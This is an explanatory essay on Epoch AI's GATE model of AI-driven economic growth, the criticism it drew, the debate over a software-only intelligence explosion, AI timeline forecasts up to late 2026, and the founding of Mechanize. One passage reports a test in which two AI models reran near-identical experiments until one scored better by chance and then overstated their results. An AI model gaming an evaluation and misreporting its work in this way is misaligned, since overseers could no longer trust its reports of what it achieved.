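In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level of early 2025. Most of this spending comes before AI produces much, because the model's planner foresees the payoff. Growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year. Even with cautious assumptions about research, the world has enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks.

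With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI, a result Epoch called unrealistic. Epoch warned readers not to treat the model's results as precise predictions. Its documentation describes them as conditional forecasts, which depend on the model's assumptions and are not what Epoch expects to happen.

Three months later, in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, and Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, explained what they had learned from the model. They were surprised by how soon growth accelerated. It can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, although exceeding 30% a year requires automating 50% to 70% of them. Under the model's default settings, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely.

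GATE has three optional additions intended to moderate its growth predictions. One makes research less productive, to represent companies' inability to capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Another makes investors unsure how much work AI will ever automate, and the last stops displaced workers from changing tasks. With all three switched on, growth is still 12% a year at 40% automation, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

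Potlogea and Ho concluded that Baumol effects are weaker than sceptics think. That conclusion goes further than this evidence supports, because the additions leave most of the model's speed unchanged.

 

### The criticisms and the replies

Benzell and Fradkin (2025), in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, put the chance of 20% growth or more in 2027 at about one in a thousand. The two economists took rapid progress in AI seriously but doubted it could raise output so soon. World growth of 23% would require large gains in nearly every sector, including hand mining and cleaning. Benzell guessed that AI could take over about a quarter of work without new machines. To reach that growth, businesses would have to automate practically all of that work within two years.

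They also found that every setting produced a boom. When Benzell entered the highest value for T that the website allowed, growth still reached 10% in 2030. This is a serious flaw, because a model meant for comparing scenarios should include one in which AI changes little.

Benzell also objected to GATE's use of a single ρ for every pair of tasks, which means that trimming a hedge complements driving a bus as much as washing hair complements cutting it. He advised users to choose a strongly negative value, because the few tasks that are hard to replace will hold back the rest. Potlogea and Ho replied that much stricter bottlenecks usually don't prevent the acceleration. That is plausible when workers can move freely, but the table above shows how much less partial automation is worth when ρ is −5.

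The economist Ben Golub was more favourable in a review that Epoch AI published. He praised how GATE separates hardware from software improvements and accounts for physical limits and bottlenecks. His main reservation about the predictions was that ρ never changes. AI that starts out helping experienced professionals may later replace or supervise them, so the relationship between people and machines will probably shift during the period the model covers.

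Golub also asked Epoch to explain the trade-off between training and inference more clearly. In GATE, hard tasks are cheaper to run on larger models, yet companies usually charge the most per token for their largest models. Both can be true if a larger model needs fewer tokens, but he wanted Epoch to explain this. He questioned whether the world does too little AI research, since developers also ignore some of the harm their work could cause.

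Epoch acknowledged most of the model's omissions when it released GATE. They do not all push the results in the same direction.

| What GATE leaves out | Effect on its growth figures | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks AI may never be able to do | Too high | These tasks would permanently limit output |
| Robots | Too high | Physical work needs machines that take time to build |
| Limits on training data | Too high | More computing may not be enough to automate a task |
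| Regulation and slow adoption | Too high | Businesses may not use AI for everything it can do |
| New tasks for people | Probably too high | New human work would create new bottlenecks |
| Competition between companies | Unclear | Market power holds back output, while a race raises investment but duplicates training |
| Technical progress outside AI | Too low | Better technology would make all labour and capital more productive |
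| AI that outperforms people | Too low | It could speed up research or do work nobody can do now |

GATE assumes that AI can eventually do every task, but according to Epoch's documentation, the path up to full automation looks similar as long as AI can do a large enough share. In the worked example, output could still rise 45-fold if AI could do all but a tenth of tasks, but would roughly triple and then stall if AI could do only half.

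The time needed to build robots is a bigger problem for the near-term figures. GATE leaves it out by treating software as a perfect substitute for a worker at any task. In *On Not Feeling the AGI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, similarly complained that Epoch had left out regulatory, legal and social friction. He thought Epoch had therefore skipped the most useful question, which is what to expect if growth does not take off.

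Duplicated training probably matters less. Benzell suggested dividing the computing for training by five, because five leading companies each train their own models. But he noted that when computing grows by orders of magnitude, a factor of five might mean a delay of only a year.

Leaving out other technical progress has the opposite effect. GATE's economy can automate every job without inventing anything outside AI. Epoch excluded such inventions partly because they can make growth accelerate without limit, which makes the planner's problem very hard to solve.

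Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the model was far too conservative. In his review for Epoch, he called some of its assumptions fatal because they amount to ignoring superhuman AI. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the one he considered most likely, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research. GATE's design almost rules this out, because research depends on spending and not on how capable the researchers are. Potlogea and Ho calculated that software in the model could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by about 1,000%.

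Potlogea and Ho took comfort from critics attacking GATE as both too fast and too slow. This is weak support, because errors in opposite directions need not cancel out. Leaving out robots and regulation mostly affects the predictions for the next few years, while leaving out superhuman AI and new inventions could matter more later. GATE's predictions could easily be much too fast for 2027 and too slow for the 2040s.

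### Acemoglu's estimate

At the other extreme, Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate economist at MIT, estimated that AI would add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years. He expected businesses to profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in that time, with modest savings on each.

Putting his 5% into the simplified version of GATE gives a gain of 5% if displaced workers stay idle and about 9% if they move to other work. Both gains are several times his estimate, because the example assumes unlimited free AI labour, but they are far from explosive. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how many tasks AI will take over within a decade. GATE can't resolve this, because its result follows from T and the gap, and Epoch has only weak evidence for either.

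Potlogea and Ho argued that it is unreasonable to be nearly certain either that explosive growth will happen this century or that it is impossible. This is a fair conclusion, but a modest one for such an elaborate model, and Erdil and Besiroglu's review had already supported something close to it.

### Actual investment and the model's later history

GATE differs most clearly from reality on investment. Potlogea and Ho reported that the model's optimal investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. The model's planner spends so much for the reason Barnett gave, which is that wages worldwide total about $50 trillion a year.

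Making research less rewarding barely changed the initial figure. Adding uncertainty for investors lowered it from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho admitted they could not fully explain the gap, but took it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is better evidence that investors face obstacles the planner does not, including the risk of losing their return because of a competitor, a regulator or a technical failure.

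Spending has since grown quickly, but from a much lower base. Investment in data centres, AI hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so this is less than 0.4% of the world total. Epoch estimates that official statistics miss only about 0.3 percentage points of AI's contribution to growth in the United States.

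The planner's perfect foresight and the ease with which AI replaces workers are more likely to explain GATE's aggressive projections than its assumptions about technology. The model's software and hardware together initially improve a little more than twofold a year, while Epoch found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. The two measures differ, however, because making an existing ability cheaper is easier than creating a new one.

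Epoch has done little with GATE since the follow-up. Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett left for Mechanize in the spring of 2025, and in December 2026 the documentation still listed plans to analyze which assumptions matter most. The original documentation introduced a web playground where anyone could change the model's settings, but the current version no longer describes it.

The playground was still running in February 2026, when an Epoch researcher asked the coding agent Claude Code to rebuild it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that the agent produced a working website, but its version showed much lower growth than the original. A person would probably have needed several days to rebuild it, because GATE has more than forty settings and an unstable solver that the researcher called clunky.

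## The case against a fast takeoff and the founding of Mechanize

GATE leaves out AI that is good enough at AI research to speed up its own development, which was Ryan Greenblatt's main complaint. Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who had all worked on GATE, expected AI to take over much of the economy before it became that good at AI research. They explained why in two essays and an interview in the spring of 2025. In April they announced Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work.

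They were arguing against a fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI within months or a few years. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues had just published *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of such a takeoff. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

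The three were expressing their own views. Erdil wrote that many of his colleagues at Epoch expected AI to advance much faster than he did, and Epoch had made a podcast episode about the disagreement, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*

### Could AI improve itself without more hardware?

In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI improves its own algorithms without much more hardware. If AI could do everything an AI researcher does, better algorithms would let the same chips run more of these automated researchers, which would find still better algorithms.

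Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last if r is above 1 and takes longer if r is below 1. Erdil and Barnett's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, March 2025) cited earlier estimates that an explosion is about as likely as not if progress requires only research effort.

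Erdil and Barnett thought AI progress requires experiments as well as thinking, and experiments need chips. How much the need for experiments limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, a shortage of either input limits output however plentiful the other is. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research were similar, and thinking and experiments started with equal weight, GATE's formula for combining tasks implies that unlimited thinking would make research at most about five times faster. Erdil and Barnett wrote that an explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. They admitted that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and that the limit disappears if it is 1 or above.

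In an April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu gave some indirect evidence that hardware is important. He said that traditional software has improved by about 30% a year, roughly as fast as its hardware. AI software began improving faster when AI computing did, he said, and most of the important new algorithms come from companies with many chips. Patel objected that hardware and software could improve together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less computing power. Erdil replied that either input can be the bottleneck, so a badly run laboratory can waste its advantage in chips.

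Patel's better objection was that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Erdil answered in his essay the same month that many important innovations help only at large scale. If that is right, small experiments will miss them. The disagreement is hard to settle without knowing how often small experiments predict the results of large ones.

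Daniel Kokotajlo had asked AI researchers how they would manage with a thirtieth of their computing power. According to Patel, they expected to make about a third of their usual progress, which suggests that computing power matters less than Besiroglu thought. But Erdil pointed out that a researcher with few chips can still use what better-equipped colleagues discover. Nobody has seen the whole industry work with a thirtieth of its computing power.

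Critics also objected that this reasoning treats AI as a larger supply of ordinary researchers. If nobody were brighter than today's median person and everyone thought fifty times more slowly, technological progress would presumably be much slower. AI that is far faster and smarter than any human might therefore achieve more than additional people could.

### What a researcher does

Erdil and Barnett expected research to be among the harder jobs to automate. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important. The other eight required handling samples, using equipment or directing long studies. AI that could do all this could do most other jobs too, so they expected broad automation to come before the automation of research.

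Medical scientists are a poor comparison for a software-only explosion, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. More relevantly, Erdil told Patel that tests of AI's research ability use compact problems with a clear score, such as repairing a damaged model, while real researchers work with large codebases and vague instructions and have to decide what is worth trying. A person who can solve the compact problems can probably do this other work too, but an AI model may not be able to.

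The two also denied that AI will create most of its value through research. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. In official statistics, private companies' research accounts for 0.2 percentage points of that. Epoch AI attributed another 0.2 points to public research, bringing research's share of the growth to about a fifth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening (more equipment per worker), and the rest from better management, learning on the job and similar sources. American businesses also spend about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour, so there is far more to gain from automating ordinary work.

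A fifth is probably too low an estimate of research's share. Companies keep adding equipment partly because new technology makes it worth buying. Research accounts for half of the growth that extra capital and labour cannot explain, and crediting it with half of the growth from capital deepening as well would bring its share close to 50%. Past averages also cannot show what would happen if AI multiplied the amount of research a thousandfold. AI could also speed up its own development even if research made up only a small part of its economic value.

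### Erdil's dates and probabilities

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years for AI to automate all remote work and a 30% chance that it would do so within ten. Besiroglu told Patel that his own date was about five years, or 20%, sooner. Erdil put the chance of a software-driven burst within the decade at about 10%, defining a burst as at least a few months in which algorithms improve ten times as fast as before while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. He called his arguments against such a burst "not very strong".

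For the 20-year figure, Erdil estimated that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year and asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. At its past exponential growth rate, that would take seven or eight years. But since early 2023 the revenue had risen by a fairly constant amount each quarter, so its percentage growth was falling. The internet industry had slowed in the same way. Its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since. He therefore assumed that AI's growth rate would fall by about 30% with every doubling. Seven doublings would then take about 26 years, rather than seven at a steady pace.

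Erdil also compared the computing power of chips and human brains. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, all human brains together perform about 10^25. The world's Nvidia data-centre chips could perform 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024. If prices kept falling at the current rate, $10 trillion a year would buy 10^26 in 20 years, which he took as roughly the point at which AI's work would become more economically important than people's.

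Erdil offered evidence against the idea that an AI model might need far less computing than a brain to do the same job. He cited AI companies' revenue, which was only about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent chip, close to world output per person, and had not risen since ChatGPT appeared. Revenue is a crude measure, because competition can hold it down while the models become more useful.

Besiroglu reached a similar conclusion by counting breakthroughs. By his count, AI had gained a major ability, such as language or abstract reasoning, about once every three years, or once per thousandfold increase in computing. It still lacked several, including working coherently for long periods and acting independently. He thought computing could grow only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before it took up a substantial share of world output. He said he would change his mind if AI could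 finish an unfamiliar new video game, or if OpenAI's revenue reached about $500 billion.

### Why they still expected explosive growth

Someone can hold all these views and still expect growth like GATE's. A software-only explosion stalls when chips and data run out. If AI also works in chip factories, power stations and construction, the economy can produce more of whatever is scarce. Growth then speeds up, but only after AI has automated a lot of work, so the acceleration does little to bring full automation forward. Erdil and Barnett called this a "general automation explosion". Besiroglu told Patel that talking about an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, when farming, transport, finance and cities had changed as well.

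Patel asked whether AI could skip the wider economy and build a self-expanding city of robot factories in a desert. Erdil found that much more plausible than a software-only explosion. But chipmaking depends on suppliers around the world, and widespread use of AI produces data on how to do people's jobs.

The public would get much more warning if Erdil and Barnett are right, because AI would displace workers in several visible waves before it transformed science or growth. In a software-only explosion, most of the change could happen inside a few companies first.

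### The evidence from 2026

By late 2026 AI was noticeably speeding up AI research. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

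The group, which includes Kokotajlo, had already been shortening its forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, all the update's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

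| Who | When | What AI can do | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil | April 2025 | All remote work | 30% by 2035, median about 2045 |
| Kokotajlo, for the AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Replace a leading company's software engineers | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Replace the best AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | All white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

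Epoch's own test found much less ability to do research independently. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their results. Two newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still could not fully match its improvement.

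These findings are compatible. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, AI agents now write code and run experiments at AI companies, while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. That supports Erdil's point that research takes more than solving well-defined problems. But it counts against his and Barnett's argument that automating parts of research had never sped it up dramatically, although a 1.7-fold gain is still far from the tenfold burst Erdil thought unlikely.

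The speed-up also doesn't settle whether hardware limits progress, because Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. Testing that would require a company whose algorithmic progress kept accelerating while its stock of chips stayed nearly the same. The theoretical case for an explosion has also developed. The November update uses a simple model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought. The model predicts superintelligence in about a year if a software-only explosion happens at all.

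Erdil's 20-year median now looks much harder to defend than his doubts about a software-only explosion, but the two are connected. When Patel asked how likely such an explosion would be if AGI arrived in 2027, Besiroglu answered "quite high", because hardware would not have had time to grow much.

### What Mechanize sells

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize on 17 April in *Mechanize, Inc*. The company would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". They wrote that current models were unreliable, lost track of long tasks and could not carry out long-term plans, and that training them on realistic work would help.

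Mechanize compares one of its training tasks to the take-home test a job applicant might get. The model receives instructions and a workspace, for example a program with a bug to fix, and a grader then scores its work. Mechanize sells the tasks to AI developers and does not train models itself. The developers use the scores for reinforcement learning, a method DeepSeek used to train R1.

The grader is the difficult part, because a program can check whether software works, but judging whether a manager handled a dispute well is much harder. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* doubted that the method would work for such jobs, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible'*.

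The founders described the potential market as "absurdly large" because American workers earn about $18 trillion a year and workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion. No seller of AI could collect all of that, since competition would push the price of automated work well below the wages it replaced. Erdil's own estimate for remote work, which could be automated without robots, was only about $20 trillion.

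Mechanize's backers were Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison, Sholto Douglas, Marcus Abramovitch and Patel. Friedman had also paid for FrontierMath's pilot, and Patel disclosed his stake when he published the interview.

The business follows from the founders' forecasts. If most of AI's value lies in ordinary work, and models mainly lack the ability to carry out long, messy tasks, then giving them realistic practice is very valuable. If a software-only explosion is also unlikely, speeding up automation looks much less dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks several of these beliefs are wrong, but he wrote in *You Better Mechanize* that they made the decision to start the company "highly overdetermined".

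### The backlash

Dyos (2025) reported in *Fortune* that social media users ridiculed Besiroglu and questioned Epoch's integrity. *Arab Times* quoted an Epoch director's sarcastic post that a "comms crisis" was just the birthday present they had wanted. Trust in Epoch was already low after the FrontierMath dispute.

Some of the harshest criticism came from people worried about AI safety. Epoch's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, supports work on reducing AI's dangers, and critics felt that the founders had used jobs funded by safety-minded donors to prepare a company that would hasten those dangers. They became more worried when Mechanize chose to automate software engineering first, because that is the skill AI most needs to improve itself. The founders could answer, based on their forecasts, that programming is simply a large and growing share of white-collar pay, but this won't convince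 anyone who takes *AI 2027* seriously.

One forum commenter suggested that charitable grants had in effect funded the startup. When asked for a source, the commenter cited only the founders' earlier jobs at Epoch. Those jobs are evidence that donors paid for research the founders learned from, but not that any grant went to Mechanize. The commenter also thought a tweet implied that Mechanize had bought intellectual property from Epoch. If so, some of Mechanize's work began at Epoch, but Mechanize paid for it.

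The essays themselves provide better evidence of a conflict of interest. In March, Erdil and Barnett used Epoch's newsletter to advise AI companies that automating ordinary office work would be more profitable than building AI that excels at scientific reasoning. Weeks later they founded Mechanize to sell training tasks for automating that work. Epoch also published Erdil's essay on timelines nine days after Mechanize launched. The founders probably believed what they wrote, since Erdil and Besiroglu had been studying automation's effect on growth since at least 2023, but readers in March could not have known that Erdil and Barnett might soon profit from the advice.

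Besiroglu told *The New York Times* that the founders wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". They defended this aim in their announcement by promising much higher living standards and new goods and services. Besiroglu expected wages to stay high for a while and people with homes or retirement savings to gain from rising asset values. People who own little would miss out on those rising values and would depend on governments to share the gains.

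Mechanize later argued in an essay on technological determinism that automation will come regardless of who builds it. This is in tension with the founders' wish to bring it about as soon as possible. If the company can make automation arrive sooner, it also leaves society less time to prepare, which is what its critics care about.

### Epoch and Mechanize since the split

Epoch lost its associate director and two of its most prolific writers, while Jaime Sevilla stayed on as director. Epoch lists an $8.5 million grant from Coefficient Giving in April 2025, so it kept its main source of money despite the departures. A grant that large was probably under discussion before the launch, so it is weak evidence of what the funder thought of Mechanize. After FrontierMath, Epoch had promised disclosures about work for AI companies, but those promises would not have covered employees planning to start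 one.

Erdil and Barnett had advised that tracking AI's ability to do ordinary work would probably matter more than tracking its ability to do research. Epoch has since moved towards studying AI's research ability. In June 2026 it published a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, and the test by Owen and Bye followed in October.

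According to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, Mechanize has between 30 and 50 employees and announced in April 2026 that it had raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation. The company still describes automating all valuable work as its long-term goal, but it currently focuses on software engineering, where a program can check much of the result.
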